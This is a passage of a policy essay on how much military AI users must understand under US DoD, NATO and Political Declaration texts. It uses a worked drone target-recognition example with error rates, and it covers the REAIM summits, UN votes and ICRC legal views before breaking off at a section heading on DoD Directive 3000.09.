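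The differences may be growing. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, reports that European governments had assumed AI-enabled weapons bought from the United States would comply with the shared principles. It argues that the second Trump administration has since put speed first and set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy. A change of priorities does not prove that any particular American system is harder to understand, but it makes assuming compliance riskier for European buyers and gives them good reason to ask for the test results before signing a contract.

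## The Political Declaration's test of knowing capabilities and limitations

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* deals with understanding in two of its ten measures. Under measure F, a state's defence specialists should be able to inspect how developers built a system. Under measure G, the state should train the people who use a system, or approve its use, to understand what it can and cannot do. Unlike the DoD and NATO principles, measure G also states the purpose of this understanding. People should understand enough to make "appropriate context-informed judgments" about using the system and to resist automation bias.

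### Who must learn what

Steene and Jenks interpret the people who "use or approve the use" of a system as "operators and/or commanders". On that reading, a state that trained only its engineers and testers would not meet Measure G, but it might be able to argue that it met the DoD principle, which refers to "relevant personnel". Measure G also makes the state responsible for the training, while the DoD principle does not specify who is responsible.

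It is less clear who else counts as a user. Suppose the drone's operator reports a military vehicle, and an intelligence officer at headquarters adds it to a list of possible targets. She is acting on the model's output, perhaps without knowing that a model produced it. "Use" can reasonably include what she does, but the wording doesn't settle whether it does. A legal adviser who checks the list neither uses the drone nor approves its use, although the Defense Innovation Board thought that legal advisers needed an appropriate understanding too. Senior officials who clear the drone for service come under measure C, which Steene and Jenks read as covering development and deployment but not use. On that reading, these officials might not need the training that the commander gets.

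These people must understand "the capabilities and limitations of those systems", which is less than the DoD principle lists. An operator can meet measure G without knowing that the developers collected all their training images in summer, as long as she knows that the boxes are unreliable in snow. A general course in machine learning would not be enough, because "those systems" are the ones she works with. A certificate of attendance would not be enough either, because people must understand the systems after the training.

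### A test for "sufficiently"

To check whether operators have an "appropriate" understanding under the DoD principle, a trainer must first decide what it should be appropriate to. Under Measure G, operators need to understand enough to make the judgments their job involves. The trainer could show them boxes from a clear summer road, a snowy field and a civilian highway, and ask what they would do with each. Operators who would report the snow boxes as readily as the summer ones don't yet understand the drone sufficiently, even if they can describe in detail how training adjusts a model's numbers. An operator who asks for a second look in the snow may pass without being able to describe that process.

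The commander would need a different exercise, because the commander decides whether to fly the drone over that highway and what checks to order. The same sentence therefore requires different levels of understanding for different jobs.

The test is imprecise because its purpose clause again uses the word "appropriate". Two commanders who know about the winter failures could decide differently, one grounding the drone and the other flying it with a second person checking every box. Measure G doesn't settle which of them is right, and probably shouldn't, but it does rule out a decision by someone who had never heard of the failures.

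A limitation that nobody has found is a harder case. If the contractor never tested the model in winter, the state cannot teach operators that the boxes fail in snow. Measures H and I help a little, because they call for systems to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. Operators can then at least learn that nobody has tested the drone in winter.

The aim of reducing automation bias adds a requirement about how operators behave. An operator may know that the boxes are poor in snow and still accept the 300th one at the end of a long shift. Only experiments can show whether training reduces that risk. Steene and Jenks suggest that training under measure G could include the law of armed conflict. The drone's operators might then learn about unreliable boxes in the same lesson as their duty to distinguish civilians from military targets.

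### Inspection by specialists

Measure F is close to the last clause of the DoD principle. States should ensure that the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind their military AI are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". According to Steene and Jenks, those personnel should be able to understand and audit this material, but the measure does not require this for anyone outside the state's defence establishment. Measure F therefore gives journalists, parliamentary committees and allies no access.

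The two measures sensibly divide the work between auditors and operators. An auditor with access to the training images may notice that none of them shows snow. The operators need to know what the auditor concludes from this, but they don't need to see the images.

The weak point is how that conclusion reaches them. Measure F makes audits possible but does not require anyone to carry one out, and neither measure requires auditors to pass their findings to trainers. One could fairly argue that a state cannot fulfil measure G without passing them on, and Steene and Jenks advise reading the measures as a whole. But auditors and trainers may work in different organisations, and if the finding about snow stays in the audit file, each organisation can claim to have done its part.

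Measure F is also difficult to apply to imported systems. Libya and Malawi have endorsed the Declaration. If either buys the drone abroad, measure F, read literally, still requires its own personnel to be able to audit how the developers built it. The seller's government has no matching duty to share the files with them, so the buyer would have to negotiate access in the contract.

### What changed between February and November 2023

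Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reprints the February version. The table compares the wording on care, records and training, using the letters from the November version.

| Measure | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| E, care | "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "appropriate care" |
| F, records | "auditable methodologies, data sources, design procedures, and documentation" | the same four items, "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel" |
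| G, judgment | personnel "can make context-informed judgments" | "in order to make appropriate context-informed judgments" |
| G, automation bias | no mention | "to mitigate the risk of automation bias" |

Measure F became both stronger and narrower between February and November. The February wording included "auditable" but did not specify an auditor, so a contractor could claim to comply if its own staff had checked the data. The November wording gives defence personnel access and makes clear that outsiders have no right to it.

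In measure G, the February version treated understanding and judgment as two separate results of training. A later version added the words "in order to", which made judgment the standard for how much understanding is enough.

The cut in measure E is harder to interpret. The deleted phrase resembles the DoD's "responsible" principle, which covers judgment as well as care. The revised measure E mentions only care, and judgment appears only in measure G, under which states should train their people to be able to exercise it. No measure explicitly requires a human to exercise judgment whenever a system is in use.

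Steene and Jenks don't discuss the cut. They write that people who use or approve systems "must make context-informed judgments", so Steene, who helped to develop the text, may have thought the idea had survived. Any explanation for the cut is a guess. The phrase may have seemed out of place in a measure that also covers payroll software. It may also have put off some governments, since states disagree about how much human judgment the use of autonomous weapons requires. The State Department had announced no endorsers when *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* described the February version.

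The November text makes three other cuts. It drops the measure on human control over nuclear weapons, which the same article had called the February version's one significant innovation. It also drops a passage on discussing how to apply the practices to exports of military AI, which might have helped a buyer like Malawi. Finally, states were originally to "adopt, publish, and implement" principles for their armed forces, but the November text omits "publish".

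### What endorsing states promised and what followed

Endorsing states still promise to release "appropriate information" about implementation. They also promise to make their commitment public, keep discussing military AI with one another, refine the measures and promote them to other countries. The text sets no deadline or format for the information, and no body is responsible for reading it.

By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the Declaration. According to Breaking Defense, they included Japan, Germany, Turkey, Singapore, Ukraine and San Marino. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and India had not joined, nor had most Arab and Muslim-majority countries.

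A State Department official told Breaking Defense that the United States wanted that month's first meeting of endorsing states to become an annual conference. Other endorsing states would host it, and smaller groups would work between conferences. The official said the "bedrock principles", including "adequate training" and "auditable methodologies", apply to AI in the back office as well as on the battlefield. The official added that organising the conference had itself been useful because each government had to work out which of its agencies should attend.

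The meeting drew 161 representatives from 60 countries, in person or online, according to the University of Maryland's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024). States including South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were turning the measures into policy. Akin Gump reported that the three working groups would cover accountability, oversight and assurance, with chairs from Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. None had training as its named subject.

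It is hard to find an endorser that has reported publicly on measure G itself. Britain comes closest in substance, since JSP 936 requires each project to set the level of understanding that each group of people needs. But these rules don't show how many British operators have reached the required level. The briefings in Maryland might have been more revealing, but they were private.

Although the joint process stopped in 2025, individual states may have continued to exchange experience among themselves. There is little public evidence either way.

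### Later summits and the United Nations

The State Department launched the Declaration at a summit in The Hague, the first in a series called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). Fifty-seven governments, including the United States and China, supported the summit's closing "Call to Action".

The second summit, in Seoul, called for more understanding than the Declaration does. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), known as the Blueprint for Action, says that relevant personnel should be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust the outputs" of military AI. Measure G requires the drone's operator to know when its boxes are unreliable, but under the Blueprint somebody should also be able to explain why the model put a box around a particular lorry. The Blueprint's next sentence calls for more work on explainability, which suggests the drafters knew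 this was often impossible. Requiring "trust" is odd because people already tend to trust machines too much, unless it means trusting outputs only when they deserve it.

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) reports that sixty-three states adopted the Blueprint, while China, India and Israel attended but declined. The organisers did not invite Russia. The United States endorsed it, accepting wording about explaining outputs that appears in neither the DoD principle nor the Declaration, but did not regard explaining outputs as a legal requirement. In talks on autonomous weapons that year, it disagreed with Austria, Pakistan and others, who argued that weapons whose behaviour nobody can explain or trace back to a responsible person would conflict with the law of armed conflict.

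The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and its closing document returned to the Declaration's approach. REAIM (2026) calls for training the people who operate military AI and "those in the chain of command" to understand its "capabilities as well as limitations". This is clearer than measure G in two respects. "Chain of command" covers more people than those who approve a system's use, and the training should include a structured phase of familiarisation before operations begin.

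The A Coruña text also asks states to involve relevant personnel in development and testing. An operator who had worked in snow might then ask for winter tests before the contractor had finished the model. But the text has no equivalent of "in order to make appropriate context-informed judgments", so it doesn't indicate how much people must understand. It no longer says that personnel should be able to explain outputs. It mentions explainability as a challenge for testers, a risk to consider before deployment and something that good records can strengthen.

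Spain's Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsing states, which do not include the United States or China. Delegates blamed some of the reluctance to endorse it on tensions between Washington and its European allies, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Some governments were also uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document, according to Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, in Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*.

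By then the United States had also changed its vote at the United Nations, supporting the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposing the second in 2025 (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The second passed by 167 votes to 5, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also against. Its main decision was to hold three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026, not to set out what an operator must know. Understanding features more in the Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026) lists explainability, understandability and traceability among the things states called for in their submissions to that report.

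The United States' *Explanation of vote* attributes the no vote to opposition to any UN control over AI. It presents the DoD's ethical principles as evidence that American practice is the "gold standard", and welcomes talks with other countries outside the UN. It doesn't mention the Declaration, although that was an initiative of this kind. Voting no and staying out of the A Coruña text did not withdraw the US endorsement of the Declaration, but neither step suggests much interest in reviving the meetings.

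In the September 2026 talks on autonomous weapons, US and Russian delegates deleted requirements from a draft agreement for weapons to function in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation. The draft is separate from the Declaration, but the deletion matters for measure G because it is hard to train people in the limitations of an unpredictable system.

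### Whether a voluntary text can do the job

Critics object to the Declaration's form and wording. The Stop Killer Robots official who called it backwards also saw it as an attempt to undermine work on a treaty. The Secretary-General's report records a milder worry, that initiatives outside the UN could fragment the effort and weaken more inclusive talks. In Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, an analyst named Jin attributes China's refusal to sign in A Coruña partly to doubts about vague principles such as "responsible use".

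Defenders answer that the Declaration was never meant to be a treaty. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concedes that the Declaration is not a detailed framework for regulation, but calls it a blueprint for a growing consensus. The State Department official who spoke to Breaking Defense denied that the United States was trying to bypass the UN and argued that disagreement there should not stop governments from making progress elsewhere.

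The charge of vagueness seems to me overstated for measure G, although it is fair for much of the rest.

A government could run the exercise with the summer, snow and highway boxes. It could then publish how it tested operators and what share passed, without revealing to an enemy that the drone fails in snow.

The objection that the Declaration is voluntary is harder to answer, because no government has to run such an exercise or publish the result. *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), from the Singapore institute RSIS, argues that the Blueprint will achieve little unless countries commit resources to it. The same applies to the Declaration. Steene and Jenks called the Declaration "only a first step" and expected endorsing states to improve their practice by meeting regularly and sharing lessons. Without those meetings, each state decides for itself whether its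 operators and commanders understand enough.

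## How much understanding the words require

A government that decides for itself whether its people understand enough first has to separate the things they could know. For the drone, there are six:

- how to work the controls, for example to zoom in on a box or dismiss it
- the model's measured performance and operating conditions, such as the share of military vehicles it marks and the season in which testers measured that share
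- its typical failures and their signs, such as a run of boxes on farm machinery
- how the developers built and tested it, including where the training images came from
- how its internals work, meaning how millions of numbers turn an image into a box
- why it put a box around this particular lorry

Functional understanding means knowing a model's performance, operating conditions and typical failures, while mechanistic understanding means knowing how its internals work. Knowing how to work the controls, why the model drew a particular box, or how developers built it fits neither label. Someone who can work the controls may understand nothing else, and a heatmap can show part of the reason for one box to a person who has no idea how the model works. The development history matters to a unit mainly because it helps people predict failures.

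### Who has to know what

The table applies the three texts to a developer, a tester, an approver (here the drone's commander) and an operator. "Required" means the wording clearly implies that the person must have the knowledge, and "arguable" means reasonable readers could disagree. If a cell leaves out one of the four people, the text doesn't require that person to have the knowledge. The DoD entries are based on reading "relevant personnel" to include operators and commanders, and on reading the "traceable" principle together with the "reliable" principle, which calls for testing within defined uses.

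| Knowledge | DoD | NATO | Political Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Required: operator | Arguable, nobody named | Arguable: operator |
| Performance and operating conditions | Required: tester. Arguable: developer, approver, operator | Must be available, nobody named | Required: tester, approver, operator |
| Typical failures and their signs | Arguable: all four | Arguable, nobody named | Required: approver, operator. Arguable: tester |
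| How developers built and tested the model | Required: developer, tester. Arguable: approver, operator | Must be available, nobody named | Must be available to defence auditors |
| How the internals work | Arguable: developer, tester | Not required | Not required |
| Why the model gave this output | Arguable: tester, operator | Arguable, nobody named | Not required |

Only the Declaration clearly requires commanders and operators to have functional understanding. The DoD principle calls for understanding of the technology, development processes and operational methods, but an operator could arguably master all three without ever seeing an error rate. The "reliable" principle is a good reason to reject that perverse reading, but the wording does not rule it out.

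The DoD text requires somebody to know how the developers built the model. The Declaration requires less, only that defence personnel be able to find out. None of the texts clearly requires anyone to know how the model works internally.

### What two error rates leave out

People can know a model's measured performance and still misjudge its boxes, even though the figures fit on a card. The model in the earlier highway example wrongly marked 5 per cent of civilian vehicles. Suppose the contractor improves it so that it wrongly marks only 2 per cent, while still marking 95 per cent of military vehicles. The table shows the results for 10,000 passing vehicles.

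| Military share of traffic | Military vehicles marked | Civilian vehicles marked | Boxes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,900 of 2,000 | 160 of 8,000 | about 92% |
| 1% | 95 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | about 32% |

If p is the military share of traffic, the share of boxes that are correct is 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.02(1 − p)). This share falls to half when p is about 2 per cent and exceeds 90 per cent only when p is above about 16 per cent. A commander could turn this into an order, for example that a second person checks every box wherever fewer than one vehicle in six is military.

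An operator who knows only the two error rates can't tell whether nine boxes in ten will be right or one in three, so she can't make the "context-informed judgments" that the Declaration asks for. She also needs to know what share of the road's traffic is military, which no tester or model card can supply. Somebody in the unit has to estimate that share, and simply counting boxes would mislead them. On the road with 1 per cent military traffic, the model marks 293 vehicles as military, nearly three times the true number. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct the count by first subtracting the 200 false boxes expected from 10,000 civilian vehicles. Dividing the remaining 93 by 0.93, the share of military vehicles that the model detects, gives 100.

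The traffic mix matters because the operator has to decide how long to look at each vehicle and when to ask for help, and she will decide badly if she expects nine boxes in ten to be right. The mix would matter little if she had a sharp image and plenty of time to look carefully at every vehicle.

The error rates can also change. On a farm road with the same 1 per cent of military traffic, the model might mistake tractors for military vehicles and wrongly mark 10 per cent of civilian vehicles. Out of 10,000 vehicles, it would then mark 990 civilian ones, and only about 9 per cent of the vehicles it marked would be military. So the unit needs to know the model's typical failures as well as its measured performance.

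### Predicting a system and understanding it

Much of the argument about depth of understanding rests on a distinction in *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if it does so for reasons they can follow.

People can predict what a system will do without understanding how it works, and the reverse is also possible. Testers who have flown a drone over hundreds of roads may predict its error rates accurately without knowing what its model responds to. Engineers might give each drone in a swarm of 200 three rules that anyone can understand, and still be unable to predict how the swarm will move.

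In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, Marijan (2025) reports that Holland Michel further divides predictability into technical and operational kinds. A system is technically predictable if it performs as it did in testing, and operationally predictable if the people using it can anticipate what it will do. Even if the drone's model performed on the quiet road exactly as it did in tests, an operator who had never calculated the share of wrong boxes would be surprised by how high it was.

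*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) summarises the institute's finding that both properties depend on the environment and on the user's capacity to understand the system. Neither is therefore treated as a fixed quantity that a contractor can measure once. An experienced image analyst may understand a drone flying over farmland, while a new operator may not understand the same drone flying over a city.

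### The case that functional understanding is enough

Nathan Gabriel Wood, whose 2024 argument Marijan summarises, holds that a commander need not be able to explain how a system functions. It is enough to know "when it will function correctly and when it won't", and to act accordingly. Applied to the three texts, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The texts require understanding so that people can make good decisions about using a system.
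2. For those decisions, people need to know when the system works and when it fails.
3. Tests and experience can teach them this without any account of the internals.
4. Commanders already rely on weapons and people whose inner workings they can't explain.
5. A demand for mechanistic understanding would exclude many learned models that the drafters wanted armed forces to adopt.
6. So functional understanding is enough.

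The stated purpose of the Declaration's measure on training is to help people make good decisions about use. The DoD and NATO texts have a further purpose, because auditable records also help people investigate what went wrong. Marijan argues that investigators need some degree of explainability to establish whether a system malfunctioned or a person made a decision that may have led to a war crime. Investigators can take weeks, while the operator may have only seconds for each box. She needs a display that shows what the system is doing now. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, cited by Marijan, distinguish this from explaining the system's reasons afterwards.

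Wood seems right about what people need for decisions about use. A warning about snow or an estimate of the traffic would improve decisions about the drone more than an explanation of its numbers. Marijan wants operators to know somewhat more, including the principles behind a system's outputs and how a display can steer them towards a conclusion. For example, a box in bright red may get less scrutiny than the same box in grey. But this knowledge can also count as functional understanding, since a display that discourages checking is one way the whole system fails.

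The claim that tests and experience can teach people when a system fails is the weakest part of the argument. UNIDIR quotes Holland Michel's view that the failures of autonomous systems are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", partly because war produces data unlike the data in tests. Marijan cites the political scientist Jon Lindsay's point that enemies have reason to push a conflict into situations for which nobody trained the model. Tests cannot cover all of these situations, because an enemy could, for example, paint any pattern on the roof of a lorry.

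Functional understanding therefore always has gaps, and it includes knowing where they are. An operator who knows that nobody has tested the model in fog can treat the boxes it draws in fog as unproven. It is much less clear that learning about the model's internals would help her, because researchers can't yet use them to predict what a model will do in fog.

Defenders of functional understanding also compare AI with other things that commanders trust without being able to explain, such as how a scout's brain recognises a tank. An Israeli colonel quoted by Marijan was willing to accept "traceability, not explainability", and did not need to know what every "neuron" in a system was doing.

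The comparison works for commanders, but other people may still need to understand more. When a missile goes astray, an engineer can usually explain the fault, and a scout can answer questions about what he saw. The former Royal Air Force lawyer William Boothby similarly argues in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that people make mistakes too, but others can identify those mistakes and learn from them, while with AI it may be impossible to find out in time what went wrong.

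The drafters wanted faster adoption, which rules out requiring full mechanistic understanding of every system. But "appropriate" could still require a great deal of understanding for a few dangerous systems.

### The case for more

Those who think functional understanding falls short can point to the wording of two of the texts, to a known weakness of testing, and to the law:

1. The DoD principle names "the technology" and "development processes" alongside "operational methods", so knowing how well a system performs cannot be all that it requires.
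2. NATO's heading contains the word "Explainability", and a system that people can only predict is not explainable.
3. A model can reach right answers for wrong reasons, and tests may not reveal this.
4. The law of armed conflict requires users to understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects.
5. So the texts require more than functional understanding.

The point about the DoD wording is correct for development processes, but the phrase "the technology" supports it less clearly. An operator who knows that the boxes come from a learned model and a daylight camera already knows something about the technology, and that may be all the operator needs. In the 2021 memorandum, the Department of Defense wrote "understanding of technology", without "the", which sounds even more general, although the omission may be a slip.

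Kroll argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that people can understand a system without examining its internals, either through its design and purpose or through its inputs, outputs and outcomes. This kind of understanding suits the operator and commander well. Kroll also holds that people can always examine and explain a system's mechanisms, which seems too optimistic for learned models.

There is some evidence that people close to the DoD think the principle requires deeper understanding. In its course on "traceable", the Software Engineering Institute encourages staff to challenge claims that a system is "unknowable" or "opaque", and lists the rationale for a system's recommendations among the things to provide. Training material can't add to the principle, but the course makes it harder to dismiss a demand for explanations of single outputs as an outsider's misreading.

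NATO's heading matters less than the sentence beneath it, which requires applications to be "appropriately understandable". Holland Michel prefers "understandability" to "explainability" because, according to Marijan, he thinks the term covers both the technical explanation and the person's ability to follow it.

Existing explanations can also be misleading. One method trains a second, simpler model, such as a short decision tree, to imitate the outputs of the opaque one. The tree might show that the drone's model draws boxes around large, angular vehicles away from roads. It could match that model on most images and still give the wrong reason for the box around a particular lorry, because it imitates the model's outputs and not the process behind them. Marijan notes that some scholars say such methods provide "ersatz understanding". Wood worries that an explainable system may seem to need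 less supervision. These are reasons to test an explanation before giving it to operators, and reasons against reading NATO's heading as a demand for explanations everywhere.

The worry that a system may get the right answers for the wrong reasons is serious. Boothby asks in a Lieber Institute article whether good test results can justify using a system that might later apply the same faulty logic with disastrous results. The model that learned to associate military vehicles with open ground is a simple case. A tester can expose that fault without knowing the model's internals, by testing it on photographs of tanks on roads and civilian lorries in fields. But someone has to suspect the fault first, and heatmaps or other partial views of the internals can lead them to it. So testers and developers have good reason to look inside a model, even though they won't understand all of it. Operators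 only need to be warned about the faults that testers and developers find.

### What the Red Cross asks of users

The legal argument comes mainly from the International Committee of the Red Cross. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) covers weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. It expressly excludes decision-support systems, so it wouldn't apply to the drone as described so far. Suppose, then, that the army arms the drone and lets it fire at whatever it marks.

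Before activating the drone, the user must now judge whether every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. The ICRC argues that using a weapon whose output the user can't understand, predict or explain amounts to "blind firing". The weapon itself is unlawful if this problem exists in all its normal uses. If the problem arises only in particular circumstances, such as on a road full of civilian lorries, only attacks in those circumstances are unlawful.

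The ICRC's list of what the user has to understand includes how the sensors work, how the developers defined the target profile (the pattern that triggers a strike), what could go wrong in the circumstances, and how the system reacts to deception or other countermeasures. The ICRC compares this with guided bombs. An officer who knows that a bomb follows a laser can work out that smoke may defeat it, and one who knows that it relies on GPS can worry about false signals.

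A requirement for functional understanding should include some knowledge of how the system works, because performance figures don't cover conditions that testers never tried. This means knowing more than error rates, but much less than a full account of the internals. The officer understands the laser's simple mechanism well enough to make predictions that nobody has tested. For the armed drone, the equivalent would be knowing that it uses a daylight camera and responds to shape, so dusk or a tarpaulin may confuse it.

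The ICRC's position may require more, depending on what it means by "explain". In its argument, the ICRC refers to explaining a weapon's "output", which, taken strictly, would rule out most learned models in autonomous weapons. Its recommended treaty rule refers to the weapon's "effects", which a user might explain from the sensors, the target profile and the situation on the ground. Requiring users to explain only the effects is easier to defend, because the legal duty is to direct attacks at military targets and limit the harm they do.

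Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons, says that people can't sufficiently predict without sufficient understanding, and can't make sound legal judgments without prediction. The second claim is hard to dispute. Wood's argument challenges the first, since people often predict things well without understanding them. The first claim is most convincing for new situations, where there is no record to predict from.

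Boothby would require commanders to understand less than the ICRC would. In his view, they may assume that the systems their state issues are lawful, within the limits set by the legal review and the instructions for use. This division of labour is sensible, since no commander can repeat a test centre's work. But the reviewers know only that the model marks 95 per cent of military vehicles and 2 per cent of civilian ones. They can't know that a unit will fly it over a road where 99 vehicles in 100 are civilian, so the commander still has to judge whether to use it there.

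These legal arguments bear on the three policy texts only indirectly. The texts do not change existing law, while the ICRC is giving its interpretation of that law and proposing new rules. A drone could satisfy the Declaration's measure on training and still be unlawful to use in a particular attack.

### Three hard cases

The first person is an engineer who designed the model's architecture and can explain every step of its training, but has never seen a result from the field. While she stays at her own desk, she causes no problem under the Declaration, because she neither uses the drone nor approves its use. She has two of the three kinds of understanding listed in the DoD principle and lacks the third, "operational methods", which may be acceptable if other relevant personnel have it. A problem arises if the contractor sends her to the unit and she takes over the controls for a night.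 She probably knows more about the model than anyone else in the country, but she is less qualified to judge the boxes than an operator who has watched that road for a month.

The second is a commander who learned the drone's error rates thoroughly in March. In May, the contractor installs a new version, which marks 98 per cent of military vehicles instead of 95, but also wrongly marks 4 per cent of civilian ones instead of 2. On the road where 1 per cent of traffic is military, 10,000 vehicles now produce 98 correct boxes and 396 wrong ones, so the share that is right drops from about 32 per cent to 20. If the contractor's notice mentions only the better detection rate, the commander will trust the boxes more, even though a smaller share of them is right.

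The DoD principle requires relevant personnel to "possess" their understanding, and knowledge of a version no longer on the drone hardly counts. NATO's principle covers the whole lifecycle, so the ally must update the documents, but not necessarily tell the commander what changed. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* calls for states to monitor systems that update continuously so that critical safety features don't degrade. Its training measure doesn't mention updates, but the commander must understand "those systems", which most naturally means the ones in use.

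Retraining everyone after every update would be excessive. A change that makes the screen load faster, for example, does not affect anyone's judgment about a box. A workable rule would be for testers to compare the versions and for the unit to brief people whenever the difference could change a decision. The comparison has to be quick, especially if the DoD keeps to its 2026 aim of fielding the newest commercial models within 30 days of release.

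A commander's knowledge of an AI system can go out of date even if the system is not updated. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists drift, a gradual loss of performance over time, among the risks of military AI systems. For example, an unchanged model may perform worse after the enemy repaints its vehicles.

The hardest case is a general-purpose language model, which can summarise reports, translate intercepted messages, write code or suggest which target to strike first. NATO's 2024 strategy noted that AI was becoming a "general-purpose technology" and called it vital to use generative AI as soon as possible where applicable. But functional understanding depends on operating conditions, and a tool with no fixed list of uses has no complete set of conditions to learn and no single error rate that covers both translation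 and target selection.

The DoD's "reliable" principle and the Declaration's measure H both call for "explicit, well-defined uses". Treating each task as a separate use meets this standard better than a broad description such as "assisting headquarters staff with text", which is explicit but hardly well-defined. For example, testers might measure how often the model leaves out a vehicle when it summarises patrol reports, and officers would learn that rate and the typical omissions. Boothby argues in his Lieber Institute article that tests of any AI system have to reproduce the kinds of data and task that the system will meet in service.

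Even then, the officer can leave the tested use by typing one sentence. The drone's operator can see snow on the ground, but a language model's screen may look the same when an officer stops asking for summaries and asks which convoy to attack. Users therefore need to know which tasks are approved and tested, as well as general weaknesses such as invented facts and a tendency to agree with the person asking. The model will give reasons for its answer if asked, and these may be useful to check, but they are further output from the same model and may not describe how it reached the answer.

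Errors also build up when one system feeds another. Suppose the language model receives the drone's boxes from the quiet road and writes that 293 military vehicles passed. The summary matches its input, but nearly 200 of the vehicles are civilian. The officer reading it would have to understand the limits of a drone model she may not know exists. Boothby asks whether it might be impossible to explain how such linked systems work together, and whether that would make them unlawful. The three texts each deal with AI capabilities or applications and do not indicate how far back along the chain a user's understanding should go.

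### Flexibility or escape

The understanding required in these cases depends largely on how "appropriate" and "sufficiently" are interpreted. Some flexibility is unavoidable because the same DoD principle covers payroll software and targeting, and a fixed syllabus would be too heavy for the first or too light for the second. UNIDIR's finding that understandability depends on the user and the environment also counts against a single threshold. Even the ICRC, which wants binding law, proposes to ban weapons whose effects people can't "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. Drafting a treaty would involve the same difficulty as drafting the three texts.

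The objection to a word that fits every case is that it may constrain nobody. The organisation that wants to use a system usually also decides what is appropriate, and it can decide after something has gone wrong. Marijan expects armed forces to favour voluntary measures that give operators a general understanding but leave accountability vague, and expects standards to vary with each state's technical ability. *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration* (Warner and Romansky, October 2026) still called for a common way to talk about military AI.

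According to *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, Holland Michel's 2020 report recommended studying what determines the appropriate level of understandability and developing standard metrics to grade it. UNIDIR (2021) then held a discussion on what "appropriate" or "sufficient" understandability would mean for autonomous weapons and how to measure it. The same year, Spazian and colleagues described such metrics as an open technical challenge. None of the US, NATO and Political Declaration texts has since gained such a metric.

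Boothby proposes a way to keep the flexibility while reducing the vagueness. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree, and suggests that national policy set thresholds for different uses to give testers something to measure against. On a scale from zero to ten, a decision about nuclear weapons might need a ten, and other uses of force a high score. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, and nobody has shown how to reduce trustworthiness to one scale. But if a state had to publish or at least record its threshold beforehand, tests could later show that it had not met it.

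The same approach works for understanding, and it would give "appropriate" a meaning that an inspector could test. Before the drone flies, the army could require in writing that each operator be able to estimate, within a stated margin, how many of the next ten boxes will be wrong on the road she is watching. Commanders would have to know the share of military traffic below which they must order a second check. Payroll clerks would get a different and much shorter list of requirements.

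The Political Declaration gives officials the least room to avoid the requirement to understand military AI, because an operator who expects a system to be right nine times in ten when it is right only three times in ten clearly can't make the judgments the Declaration describes. NATO's principle gives the most room, since it specifies neither what the understanding is for nor who must have it. The US Department of Defense's principle falls in between.

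## How US weapons rules and toolkits apply the principle

The US Department of Defense's rules for weapons are more specific than the word "appropriate". Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, reprints the five AI principles and applies them to any AI in the weapons it covers. It also specifies who must train operators and commanders, and what an operator's screen must make clear. Projects outside the directive can use voluntary tools, mostly questionnaires and standard documents such as model cards.

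### Which drones the directive covers

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find, track and rank the candidates. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so the same recognition model can come under different rules depending on whether the drone using it is armed.

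| Version of the drone | Status | Rules on understanding | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed, and the operator reports its boxes to others | Outside the directive | Only the general AI principles | No |
| Armed, and the operator selects each target | Semi-autonomous | Rules on the screen, on training, and on technology that people can audit and explain | No |
| Armed, and it fires at whatever it marks | Autonomous | The same rules | Usually, before formal development and again before fielding |

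The last cell reads "usually" because the directive exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review. The main exemption is for weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. These weapons may not fire at people, and an operator must be able to stop them.

The unarmed drone can contribute to a wrongful strike just as the armed ones can. Its operator might report a civilian lorry as military, and an artillery battery ten miles away might then fire at it. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring the unarmed drone under the weapons rules. It might also bring in much mapping and messaging software, so the department would need to decide where the chain begins.

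### What people must understand about a weapon

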